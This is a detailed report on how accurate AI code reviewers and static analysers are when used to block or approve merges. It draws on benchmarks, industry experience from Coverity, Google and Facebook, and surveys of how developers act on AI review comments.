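Tests of newer models also mainly measure recall. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 past code changes that introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A finding counted only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78.1 per cent of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2 per cent, GLM 5.3 74.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0 per cent. These differences are too small to rank the four. The weakest model found 32.5 per cent.

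Models again improved rapidly between generations. GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8 per cent of the flaws with the same tools and settings as its successor. GPT-6 Sol found all but four of these, plus 58 that the older model had missed.

Using several models helped up to a point. All eight together found 242 of the 265 flaws, only one more than the top four. Every model missed the other 23, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent. The miss rate of a gate that requires approval from two AI reviewers is therefore not simply the product of their individual miss rates. If each misses a quarter of all flaws, the two together will probably miss more than a sixteenth.

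Specialised security tools had mixed effects on recall. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but at about ten times the typical cost and with more findings to read. It is unclear whether either tool's trade-off is worthwhile for a gate, because Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms.

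### How often AI reviewers are wrong

Precision is harder to measure than recall because somebody has to decide whether each finding is real. *SWR-Bench* (2025) avoided this by including 500 pull requests in which neither reviewers nor later fixes had revealed a significant problem, and counting every comment on them as a false alarm. Across these and 500 faulty pull requests, the models of the time had a precision of around 10 per cent or less and averaged about two false alarms per pull request.

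This method exaggerates the error rate, since a comment on a supposedly clean change may point to a real bug that nobody has noticed. *PROBE* (2026), which tests searches of whole repositories for bugs, estimates that even a perfect bug finder would have a measured precision of only 26 to 47 per cent. Such a tool would report exactly the bugs that people would fix over the next five to ten years, but many of those are not yet on the list of known bugs.

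In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) collected more than 500,000 pull requests reviewed by 18 AI tools and counted a suggestion as correct if the developer then addressed it. On this measure, precision averaged about 60 per cent and recall about 42 per cent between February and April 2026. In a separate check, experts who could not see how the developers had responded judged that 61 per cent of 150 comments described real issues.

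Greptile's precision was about 73 per cent and its recall about 37 per cent, while CodeRabbit's were about 55 and 50 per cent. Greptile's higher precision makes it better suited to blocking, and CodeRabbit's higher recall makes it better suited to approving, although neither tool's recall is high enough to make approval look safe. Recall fell sharply for all the tools on very large changes.

These scores count a correct suggestion as an effective false positive if the developer ignores it, and bugs that everybody missed do not lower a tool's recall. More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the AI review, so the researchers excluded them from the scores. Two of the paper's authors work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools it evaluates.

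A precision of 60 per cent per suggestion also cannot go straight into the blocking formula, because a gate blocks a whole change rather than a single suggestion. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) recounts a dispute over this difference in Linux kernel development. One maintainer cited a hit rate of about 60 per cent for Sashiko, and another objected that this was the rate per review and that the rate per comment was worse. If every review had three comments, each with the same independent chance of being right, a 60 per cent chance that at least one was right would mean that only 26 per cent of comments were right.

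A model's instructions also change its error rates. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five mostly older models whether short functions met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a repair. A team that wants a reason for every block may therefore get more wrong blocks. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, found that AI reviewers designed to find every hidden issue produced many spurious findings. In CRBugBench, a prompt asking for more comprehensive findings raised several models' recall by about five points at little extra cost, but the benchmark does not measure false alarms, so it cannot show how much extra work the prompt would create for people reading the reviews.

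In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the false-alarm rate in the formula. They ran their own security reviewer on 50 harmless changes, each a complete repair of a security flaw. It wrongly blocked five with one underlying model and four with another. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would mean 95 wrongful holds and a precision of 27 per cent, and blocking would be worthwhile once a bug costs 2.6 times as much as a hold. But with only 50 changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 per cent, which puts that multiple between about 1.1 and 5.6. Security repairs may also be more likely than ordinary changes to set off a security reviewer.

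Chen and colleagues also found that CodeRabbit raised a security finding serious enough to block 24 of 31 vulnerable changes, but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16. In the other eight, the author could fix what CodeRabbit had reported, pass the gate and still merge the vulnerability. The recall that matters for a block is therefore closer to 52 per cent (16/31) than to the 77 per cent (24/31) calculated from verdicts alone.

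*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 on 174 pull requests with known defects. The best systems found about a third of the defects, and the paper concludes that AI reviewers should assist people and not gate merges. Low recall is a stronger argument against letting a tool approve merges than against letting it block them, since a tool that finds only a third of the bugs can still be right whenever it raises an alarm. A high share of useful comments is not enough to justify either power. Language models judged 78 per cent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist to be useful, yet it found only 8.1 per cent of the known defects. The useful comments also included style suggestions, and missing one of those does too little harm to justify holding up a merge.

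## What static analysis taught about warnings and blocks

In the threshold arithmetic, each alarm is a separate event. But companies that have run static analysers since the early 2000s found that a developer who has seen several false alarms takes the next one less seriously. They also found that when and where a warning appeared could matter as much as whether it was correct.

### Coverity and the reports that users called false

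*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes what happened when academics turned their research analyser into a commercial product, Coverity, in 2002. By the end of 2009, about 700 customers had licensed it. They typically ran it overnight, then marked each report as a real error or a false positive.

Many of these marks were wrong, because users tended to label any confusing report as false. One programmer wrongly insisted that C allows a program to write one place past the end of an array, and the heated argument that followed ended without agreement.

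In Coverity's experience, a false-positive rate above 30 per cent easily led people to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Low trust then led users to dismiss complicated real bugs, which lowered trust further. The company aimed for less than 20 per cent in its established checks, but better analysis alone was not enough, because true reports that nobody understood could start the same cycle. It therefore abandoned some checks whose findings were hard to explain. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, which depend on the timing of operations that run at once, although they were not especially hard to find.

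This cycle adds to the harm done by a wrongful block. A gate that is wrong nine times in ten might do more good than harm in its first week, but not once people override it by habit.

Customers also wanted the same results from one run to the next, even after an upgrade. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when a new version raised the count to 3,600. Its manager was furious that the upgrade had apparently undone the work and that the old version had missed so much. Coverity then tried to keep changes in results below 5 per cent per release and banned randomness from its analysis. An AI reviewer whose comments differ between two runs on the same change would not meet that standard.

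### Three attempts with FindBugs

Google had similar trouble with FindBugs, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). In 2006 a small team began running it every night over the whole codebase and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard.

The team next sorted the new findings by hand and filed bug reports for the important ones. During a company-wide repair week in May 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44 per cent of them but fixed only 16 per cent. Many of the findings were real bugs that did not seem worth fixing.

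The third attempt posted findings as comments during code review. Google dropped it in 2011, when the company replaced its review tool, because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in FindBugs and personal settings could show two people different results for the same change. By 2014 only 35 developers at Google still ran FindBugs, and 20 of them used it just once that year.

Interviews from the same period suggest that these problems were common. Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), spoke to 20 developers, all of whom thought the tools were worthwhile. Nineteen complained that results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to customise, 15 that they interrupted work and 14 that they presented results badly, often with too many warnings. Most worked at one large company. All had used an analyser,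 so the study cannot explain why other developers never tried one.

### Infer at night and during review

Facebook's analyser Infer tracks values across functions and files. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Infer team first ran it overnight on the whole Android codebase. The team picked out 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the developer who seemed best able to fix it. Developers acted on almost none of them, although the team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of Infer's reports were false.

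The team then ran the same analysis on each change during code review and posted the findings as comments. The fix rate rose to more than 70 per cent. Developers explained that to act on a report from the overnight list, they had to drop their current task and recall a different piece of code, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code. They also said the overnight reports were often unrelated to what they were working on.

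This was not a controlled experiment, and the bugs themselves may have differed. In Google's surveys, developers considered 74 per cent of the issues flagged at compile time to be real problems, but only 21 per cent of those found in merged code. Google's explanation is that testing and review had already removed many of the worst bugs from the merged code. Infer's improvement may therefore have come partly from reporting more important bugs and partly from better timing.

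Infer achieved this fix rate with comments alone, so a block could add little. If a fifth of the reports were false alarms that developers left alone, only about one report in ten was a real bug that went unfixed. A block could add more for some kinds of bug, such as concurrency errors. Developers fixed only about half of the concurrency errors that Infer reported, though they said they valued those reports.

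### Tricorder and the effective false positive

Google's next attempt was Tricorder, a platform that runs many analysers and posts their findings in code review. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues judged it in *Tricorder* (2015) by its effective false positives, which are findings on which the developer takes no useful action. A correct finding therefore counts as an effective false positive if the developer misunderstands it and moves on, while a technically wrong one doesn't if it leads the developer to make the code clearer.

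Google allows up to 10 per cent effective false positives in code review, a limit that one of its engineers first chose somewhat arbitrarily. To watch for trouble, Tricorder puts a "Not useful" button beside each finding, along with a "Please fix" button for reviewers and, where possible, a way to apply an automatic fix. Each analyser then has a not-useful rate:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / (all "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix" clicks)

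Google puts an analyser on probation if its rate reaches 10 per cent, and its makers then have to show progress. If the rate goes above 25 per cent, Google may switch the analyser off at once. In late 2014 the rate across all analysers was typically about 5 per cent.

That figure does not measure effective false positives as the paper defines them, because a developer who silently ignores a finding leaves the rate unchanged. Sadowski and colleagues call the clicks a good signal of annoyance, but they could not measure how many findings developers had seen.

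The button also helped Google correct misunderstandings. About once a week, someone complained that a check on text formatting had miscounted, but the check was right every time. The team rewrote the message to specify which formatting code the function accepted, and the complaints stopped.

Effective false positives are a useful measure only when developers are free to ignore a finding. If the finding blocked Ana's change, her needless check against negative prices would make the false alarm count as a success. Even a warning that developers act on voluntarily may not be a real bug, so *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) separates the warnings that developers act on from those that are probably real bugs.

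The focus on false alarms matches what developers say they want. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites a survey at Microsoft in which developers were willing to miss some bugs in return for far fewer false alarms. That preference suits a tool that comments on or blocks code changes, but not one that approves them.

### Making a check binding without stopping work

Google applies stricter conditions to a check that produces a compile error, which stops the developer from building the program at all.

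| Condition | Compile error | Comment in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | None | Less than 10% |
| Repair | Easy, and automatic where possible | May take thought, with guidance |
| Subject | Correctness only | Anything with a significant effect on code quality |
| Existing violations | Google fixes them first | May remain |

Google's compilers show errors but not warnings, because its engineers found that developers ignored warnings. Some teams let an analyser block merges, usually with their own specialised checks that raise no false alarms.

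If Google turned on a new compile error while old code still broke the rule, builds would fail for people who had changed nothing. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes how the practice in the last row of the table avoids this. Engineers run the new check over the entire codebase and generate a repair for each violation. A program splits the repairs by project, tests them and sends each to the team that owns the code. Once the owners have approved the repairs and no violations remain, Google turns on the error to stop anyone from reintroducing the problem. Of the surveyed developers who received such repairs, 57 per cent were happy to have them and 2 per cent objected.

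Few organisations can fix every existing warning before they start enforcing a check. An easier method is to record a baseline, a list of the warnings that exist when the check starts, and enforce the rule only on warnings not listed there. Bessey and colleagues observed that many companies came up with this practice independently. Their rough heuristic was that a company with fewer than 1,000 reported bugs would fix them, while one with more would record a baseline. Leaving old bugs alone can be sensible, since changing code that has worked for years may break it. The practice is still current, and PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026), the manual of a commercial analyser, recommends it to teams that want to start with new code and return to the old warnings later.

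A baseline works only if the tool can recognise an old warning after the code around it has moved. Google's third attempt to use FindBugs sometimes presented old issues as new. Infer compares the bug type and the message content but not the line number, so adding a line at the top of a file does not make every warning below it look new. Tricorder shows most findings only on changed lines, which is simpler but can miss problems that a change causes elsewhere. If Ana deletes the only line that uses a variable, the warning falls on the variable's declaration, which she did not change, so Google makes an exception for that check.

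Automatic fixes make a binding check easier to obey. By 2018, developers at Google applied about 3,000 such fixes a day from within the review tool. But a fix for a false alarm can do damage. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a warning about an apparently unused piece of data in a program. Deleting the data, as the rule's documentation advised, would have broken the program. A later version of the analyser corrected the mistake. Google tests each repair and sends it to the code's owners, which gives people a chance to catch such cases.

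Facebook introduces checks more gradually in its security analyser, Zoncolan. A new category of check first reports only to security engineers, who examine its findings across the whole codebase. Once they have tested it extensively, it can also run on new changes, where the engineer on call confirms each alarm and blocks the change if necessary. Only the most reliable categories comment directly to the author, and the decision to block stays with a person. By 2019, about a third of the categories ran on new changes.

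All these methods rely on rules that a team can test one at a time. With an AI reviewer, a team cannot easily turn one reliable check into a block or confirm that the existing code no longer contains a given problem.

### Suppressions and how they decay

Developers can also silence individual warnings. A suppression is usually a comment in the code that stops the analyser from reporting violations of a certain rule on a line, in a function or throughout a file. An ignore list in the tool's settings does the same for whole folders or rules. If the negative-price alarm came from a static analyser, Ana could suppress it on that line. If the gate failed on any warning, she would in effect be overriding it herself, although Ben could see the suppression in the pull request. Unlike an ordinary override, the suppression would stay in force after the merge.

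Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects, about one per 900 lines of code. Fourteen of the projects had none, while a single project had 3,200. The number in a project generally grew over time.

In the ten projects studied closely, 50.8 per cent of suppressions no longer hid a warning. Often a developer had fixed the problem and left the suppression comment in place. In 99 cases the comment named a rule that the analyser's makers had since renamed.

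A suppression can also start to hide warnings that nobody has considered. The researchers found 59 probable cases among 1,537 suppression histories. In one file, a comment near the top silenced three warnings at first and 56 more later, some over a thousand lines below it. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who introduced the hidden warnings had not written the suppression.

False alarms explain only some of this. They accounted for 34 per cent of the reasons in the study, but more than half of that sample came from students' projects. In the professional Python projects, false alarms made up 31 per cent. In another 49 per cent, the developers accepted that the warning was correct but chose not to act, mostly because they preferred their own coding conventions. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of 1,425 Java projects, also found that false positives accounted for a minor share of suppressions.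 A more accurate analyser would therefore still produce many warnings that developers want to silence. Turning off rules a team disagrees with would remove more of them.

Teams can slow the decay by suppressing single lines instead of whole files and by regularly checking for suppressions that hide nothing. Pylint, the Python analyser in the study, can list these, but the option is off by default. Microsoft (2025) has changed its C++ analyser to keep better track of suppressions and their reasons, so that people can audit them. But a written reason helps only if somebody rereads it. If Ana gives the database rule as her reason and the shop later drops that rule, the warning becomes correct but stays hidden. Some developers whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted to record this kind of conditional judgement.

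### AI filters for analyser warnings

*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) notes that false positives remain a major reason developers distrust analysers. Researchers and companies now use language models to sort the warnings before people see them.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested such filters at the Chinese company Tencent, where an analyser scans every commit as part of the gate. A developer inspects each alarm, and a second person rechecks any that the first judged false. Each inspection takes about ten minutes. More than 90 per cent of alarms are false, counting those that the researchers had to leave out of their test for lack of context. At nine false alarms per real bug, each inspected twice, Tencent spends about three hours dismissing false alarms for each bug it confirms.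 Coverity's experience suggests that people would ignore such a tool, but Tencent's inspections are compulsory, and the five employees the researchers interviewed said that people took the alarms seriously.

The test used 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs. Simply asking a model whether an alarm was real worked badly. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, removed only 26 per cent of the false alarms this way. The best method used further static analysis to work out the conditions under which a bad value could reach the faulty line, then had the model judge whether those conditions could occur together. Depending on the model, this removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false alarms, kept 75 to 88 per cent of the real bugs, and cost at most 12 cents per alarm.

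With Claude Opus 4, the combined method raised precision from 24 to 83 per cent, which would make a block far easier to tolerate. It also discarded about 13 of the 105 real bugs. At 20 minutes per false alarm, it would save roughly 100 hours of inspection, or about eight hours for each bug lost. Whether the time saved justifies losing those bugs depends on what they are. The calculation resembles the one for approvals, because a filter that deletes a warning in effect approves the code on that point without anyone seeing the decision.

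*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) explains why deleting a warning demands stronger evidence than confirming it. One example of a crash proves a bug is real, but dismissing the warning means claiming that no run of the program can trigger it. The paper's system, EVIDENT, therefore leaves the decision to a conventional analyser. A language model finds the relevant code and builds a small test setting around it, and the analyser checks whether the error is possible there. On 200 warnings from Android device drivers, EVIDENT removed 49 to 64 per cent of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 confirmed bugs. Filters in which the model made the final decision lost real bugs with every model tested. EVIDENT leaves people more false alarms to read, and its safety depends on the test setting matching the conditions in which the real code runs.

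It is also unclear how much models rely on an analyser's report when the report is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that evaluations of these combined systems measure the final result without isolating how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence.

A company can use a filter without letting it make the final decision. Du and colleagues suggest that their filter could replace at least one of Tencent's two rounds of inspection, so a person would still look at each alarm once. At Facebook, Zoncolan alarms that are too uncertain to send to the code's author as comments go to the engineer on call or into a list for security specialists, so a low ranking delays the discovery of a real bug but doesn't hide it from everyone.

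## How AI reviewers choose their comments and what developers do with them

An AI reviewer usually generates more findings than it posts on a pull request, because several steps first remove those that look wrong, repeated or trivial. Like filters for static analysers' warnings, these steps can discard reports of real bugs without anyone noticing.

### From a code change to a comment

Anthropic's review service follows a typical sequence. It gathers context from the codebase, generates candidate findings, verifies them, merges duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts them. Teams can cap the number of minor remarks. Each step can let a false alarm through or lose a real bug.

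| Step | How a false alarm can get through | How a real bug can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Gather context | The tool doesn't read a file that makes the code safe | The tool doesn't read a rule that the code breaks |
| Generate candidates | The model misjudges what the author intended | The model checks the main purpose of the change but not its side effects |
| Verify | The checker repeats the first model's mistake | The checker finds too little evidence for a real bug |
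| Merge duplicates | Two wordings of one false alarm look like separate findings | Two bugs on the same line look like one |
| Rank and cap | The model grades a trivial remark as serious | The model grades a serious bug as minor, and the cap hides it |
| Post | An old false alarm returns when the code changes | The comment arrives after the merge |

Missing context would cause both kinds of error in Ana's pull request. A tool will raise the negative-price alarm if it never opens the file with the database rule, and it can't detect the limit of one purchase per voucher without reading the feature request.

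Early tools gave the model little context. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes one that provided only the changed lines and the function around them. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), by the internet company Cloudflare, reports that when its engineers first gave a model just the changed lines, it suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it.

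OpenAI trained a dedicated reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Copilot also reads the issues and pull requests linked to a change, according to GitHub's March 2026 post *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. If Ana had linked the feature request, Copilot would at least have had access to the single-use rule.

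A model can miss a bug on one run and find it on the next, so newer tools run several reviews at once. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes three tiers of Copilot's reviewer. Lite runs four reviewers and posts a finding if enough of them report it. Balanced runs three and has another AI reviewer check their findings. Max runs eight reviewers across three models, also with a checker. In GitHub's tests with a budget of $3 per review, combining an OpenAI and an Anthropic model caught 66.2 per cent of critical bugs, compared with 61.3 per cent for the best single-model setup.

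Voting can improve both precision and recall. Suppose again that each review has a 50 per cent chance of catching Ana's crash and a 20 per cent chance of raising the false alarm about negative prices, independently of the others. If a finding needs two votes out of four, the tool will post the crash 69 per cent of the time and the false alarm 18 per cent, both better than a single review. Posting everything that any of the four reported would raise the figures to 94 and 59 per cent.

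But the reviewers' mistakes may not be independent. If none of the four opens the file with the database rule, all of them may raise the false alarm, and the vote will confirm it. A checker that searches outside the changed lines is more likely to catch such an error. In an example from GitHub, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but another file already handled that case, so Copilot had reason to drop the warning.

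A checker can also run the code. The models that Jin and Chen tested often rejected correct functions, so they ran each rejected function and the model's proposed repair against tests, then revised the verdict according to the results. This lowered the share of correct functions rejected by 7.5 to 67.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The method needs good tests. Nothing in the shop's test suite covers a mistyped voucher, so Ana's code and a repaired version would both pass, and a filter that relied on those tests might discard the report of the crash. Jin and Chen's filter also generated additional tests.

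The customer controls some of the later steps. Anthropic's sample instructions limit the reviewer to five nits per review, with any others given only as a count in the summary. A team can tell the service to post only Important findings after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through seven rounds of review over style. The team can also require every claim about the code's behaviour to cite a specific line, which should reduce false alarms based on misleading names.

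After filtering, Copilot's Lite and Balanced tiers each post just over one finding per review, and Max posts about two. Three quarters of Balanced's comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of the three tiers. GitHub estimates that Lite catches 57 per cent of issues at a median cost of $0.19 per review, Balanced 61 per cent at $1.18, and Max 67 per cent at $7.90.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested whether AI reviewers miss fewer faults when they use more effort. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework, at low, medium and high effort. All the changes had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 67 per cent of the wrong changes at low effort and 45 per cent at high effort, and no other model or setting had a lower rate. These figures may overstate the problem,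 because in 32 of the 55 cases the original request may not have required the behaviour that the change got wrong.

The same experiment gives a false-alarm rate, which most tests of AI reviewers lack. The models rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, about 9 per cent, which is not far from the 6 per cent assumed in the example of a thousand changes. Most of these false alarms were about behaviour that Django's official fix also has. So a reviewer can describe the code accurately and still ask for something the project doesn't want.

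### Why vendors trade recall for precision

A stricter filter usually raises precision and lowers recall. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall because people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy. They judge a comment by its expected benefit minus its expected costs:

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the further harm from a false alarm. Posting is worthwhile when the result is positive, or when

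*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another twenty. A comment about a bug that would waste five hours is worth posting if it has at least a 30/320, or 9 per cent, chance of being right. A style remark that saves fifteen minutes needs at least a 30/35, or 86 per cent, chance. A remark that saves less than ten minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly correct, which is a good reason to cap nits.

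On these numbers, a tool should post even doubtful findings about serious bugs. The case for holding them back depends on how much each false alarm reduces developers' trust in the tool. If one false alarm led a developer to ignore one later, equally serious bug, *F* would rise to five hours and the threshold to 52 per cent. Coverity's experience suggests that false alarms do reduce trust, but nobody has measured *F* for an AI reviewer.

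OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. It designs the automated checks used in training to catch as many mistakes as possible, and it tolerates false alarms because they don't wear out a human reader. GitHub has moved toward precision. It aimed for thoroughness when it began building Copilot's reviewer in 2024, but by March 2026 it preferred no comment to an unhelpful one, and Copilot posted nothing in 29 per cent of reviews.

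If a tool posts only high-confidence findings, a review with no comments is weaker evidence that the code is sound. A vendor that wanted one tool to both comment and approve could leave doubtful findings out of the comments but have the tool withhold approval if one of them is serious.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In a talk with the same title as their paper, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that people had already begun to rely on the reviewer this way, although OpenAI's monitoring of missed issues did not yet suggest a major problem. OpenAI also reported that fewer merged pull requests needed later bug fixes, but gave no figure.

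### How developers respond

AI comments are now routine in code review. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 companies. By March 2026, 80 per cent of them used AI review tools. AI agents wrote 23.3 per cent of the review comments.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there between July and August 2026. They asked 1,202 respondents what they did with AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing:

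| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Checked whether comments were valid or relevant | 89% |
| Used them to understand the change or guide attention | 57% |
| Dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones | 56% |
| Endorsed or expanded on useful ones | 51% |
| Followed up with the author | 47% |
| Mostly ignored them | 4% |

Respondents could choose several answers, so the 89 per cent is the share of people who check AI comments at least sometimes, not the share of comments they check. Even so, these respondents gave AI comments far more attention than developers at Google gave FindBugs, which they almost entirely ignored. But the survey invited people who had recently commented on code, and only 9 per cent of them gave usable answers, so it may overrepresent developers who take review seriously.

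Reviewers also use AI themselves to generate comments. Of 996 respondents, 46 per cent chose which generated comments to post, while 23 per cent had them posted automatically without changes. One interviewee was embarrassed when an agent posted many comments of doubtful value on a colleague's pull request. Another let a bot post on its own until colleagues complained, and now runs it privately and filters the results.

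The most common complaint, made by 54 per cent of respondents, was that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Fifty-three per cent said the comments were too long or complex at least half the time, and 35 per cent said they were inaccurate that often. Forty-six per cent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents offered useful remedies for the other most severe problems, such as incomplete or long-winded comments, but none for overreliance.

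Most respondents believed that AI had made their reviews better (78 per cent) and faster (68 per cent). Yet those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty than other respondents in keeping up with the volume of pull requests, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Faster reviews may also fail to offset the growth in work, since 60 per cent said they saw oversized changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13 per cent less often.

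Earlier tools drew more basic complaints. At Ericsson, nine developers used a reviewer built on open models such as Llama 2 for fifteen days, and four said it saved them time. Four developers said the unsatisfactory reviews merely explained the code, three said the reviews focused on irrelevant areas, and two said they were factually wrong.

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied a GPT-4 reviewer at the appliance maker Beko. They examined 4,335 pull requests, including 1,568 from after the tool was introduced. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although it fell by about half in one of the three projects. People wrote about as many comments as before, so the tool added to human review without replacing it. One developer feared that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists,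 the bot would have written it".

Beko required authors to label each comment before merging. Authors labelled 73.8 per cent of 1,408 comments as resolved and closed the other 26.2 per cent without acting on them. The share labelled as resolved ranged from 55 to 90 per cent across projects. The researchers acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "Resolved" for comments they had not acted on.

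### What an action rate measures

An action rate is the share of a tool's findings that lead to a change in the code. At OpenAI, authors changed the code after 52.7 per cent of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate was 46 per cent for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53 per cent for those written by people.

Many other studies count resolved discussions instead, because resolution is easier to measure. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments in popular Python projects on GitHub. People had resolved 72.9 per cent of Copilot's comments, 67.2 per cent of Cursor's and 54.8 per cent of Codex's.

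A resolved discussion doesn't prove that anyone fixed the bug. A developer could reformat the lines that cause a crash, close the discussion and leave the bug in place. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) used artificial histories of small programs to test rules for judging whether a problem had been fixed. One rule counted a problem as fixed once the commented lines had changed. In cases where the problem was still present, it wrongly marked 73 per cent as fixed. That figure depends heavily on the scenarios in the test, so it can't be applied to real projects. But the test illustrates that the rule can fail when an edit doesn't repair the bug or when a later change brings it back.

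Counting resolved discussions can also make a tool look worse than it is. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment without closing the discussion. Among the rest, developers most often rejected a comment because the code was deliberate (112 cases), and next most often because the comment was wrong (67 cases). Most unresolved comments had received no reply, so developers' reasons for leaving them unresolved are unknown.

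Even a genuine change to the code doesn't prove that the comment was right. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that some AI comments made no sense but looked plausible enough that authors followed them and introduced new problems. An author may also comply because that takes less effort than arguing. Ana, for example, might accept a harmless extra check rather than explain the database rule.

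Tools are making it easier for developers to act on review comments. According to Anthropic, a developer can tag Claude on a comment and have it write and push the fix. Cynthia and colleagues found that people resolved 75.5 per cent of comments that came with a ready-made code change, compared with 64.6 per cent of other comments. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the comment's length, clarity and type of explanation. They did not measure whether the comments were correct, so those with ready-made changes may have been resolved more often because their findings were better or because the changes were easier to accept.

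Suppose a tool posts 100 comments, of which 60 are correct. Developers act on 48 of the correct comments and 16 of the wrong ones, so the action rate is 64 per cent. The vendor then adds a button that applies each suggestion, and developers act on the same 48 correct comments but on 28 of the wrong ones instead of 16. The action rate rises to 76 per cent although the tool's precision is still 60 per cent, and the codebase gains twelve more needless or harmful changes.

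Comparing the action rate with experts' judgements doesn't fully solve this problem. The two figures nearly matched in CodeReviewBench, but they could match even if developers and experts disagreed about many individual comments. In the example, before the button appears, the action rate of 64 per cent is close to the precision of 60 per cent, even though authors ignore 12 correct comments and follow 16 wrong ones. A better test would have experts judge the comments developers followed separately from those they rejected.

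The subject of a comment also affects the action rate. About 88 per cent of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned functional defects, compared with 18 per cent of Copilot's, which also covered documentation and alternative designs. In general, people resolved comments about maintainability more often than comments about functional defects. Copilot's higher rate is therefore poor evidence that it is better at finding bugs. A vendor could raise its rate by posting more simple suggestions about wording and fewer difficult findings about behaviour.

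### Ratings and reasons for rejecting a comment

Vendors also ask developers to rate comments. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each finding, collects the ratings after the merge and uses them to tune its reviewer. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its own engineers had marked less than 1 per cent of findings as incorrect. This figure does not include wrong comments that developers ignored without rating, and clicks on the "Not useful" button in Google's Tricorder have the same limitation.

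Developers' ratings of a tool can differ from how often they act on its comments. More than 80 per cent of reactions to OpenAI's reviewer were positive, but authors changed the code after only about half of its comments. Some people may approve of a comment without acting on it, and those who react may not be typical. Quick ratings can also be mistaken. Trębacz described thinking a Codex comment was wrong until an hour of investigation showed it was right. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to evaluate comments, but they found it hard to judge code they did not maintain.

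In August 2026 GitHub began letting people give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". The last two distinguish a correct comment that the developer chooses not to act on from a false alarm. A vendor can respond to false alarms by improving verification, and to unwanted but correct comments by learning the team's preferences. But "Addressed" covers both a repaired bug and an unnecessary change.

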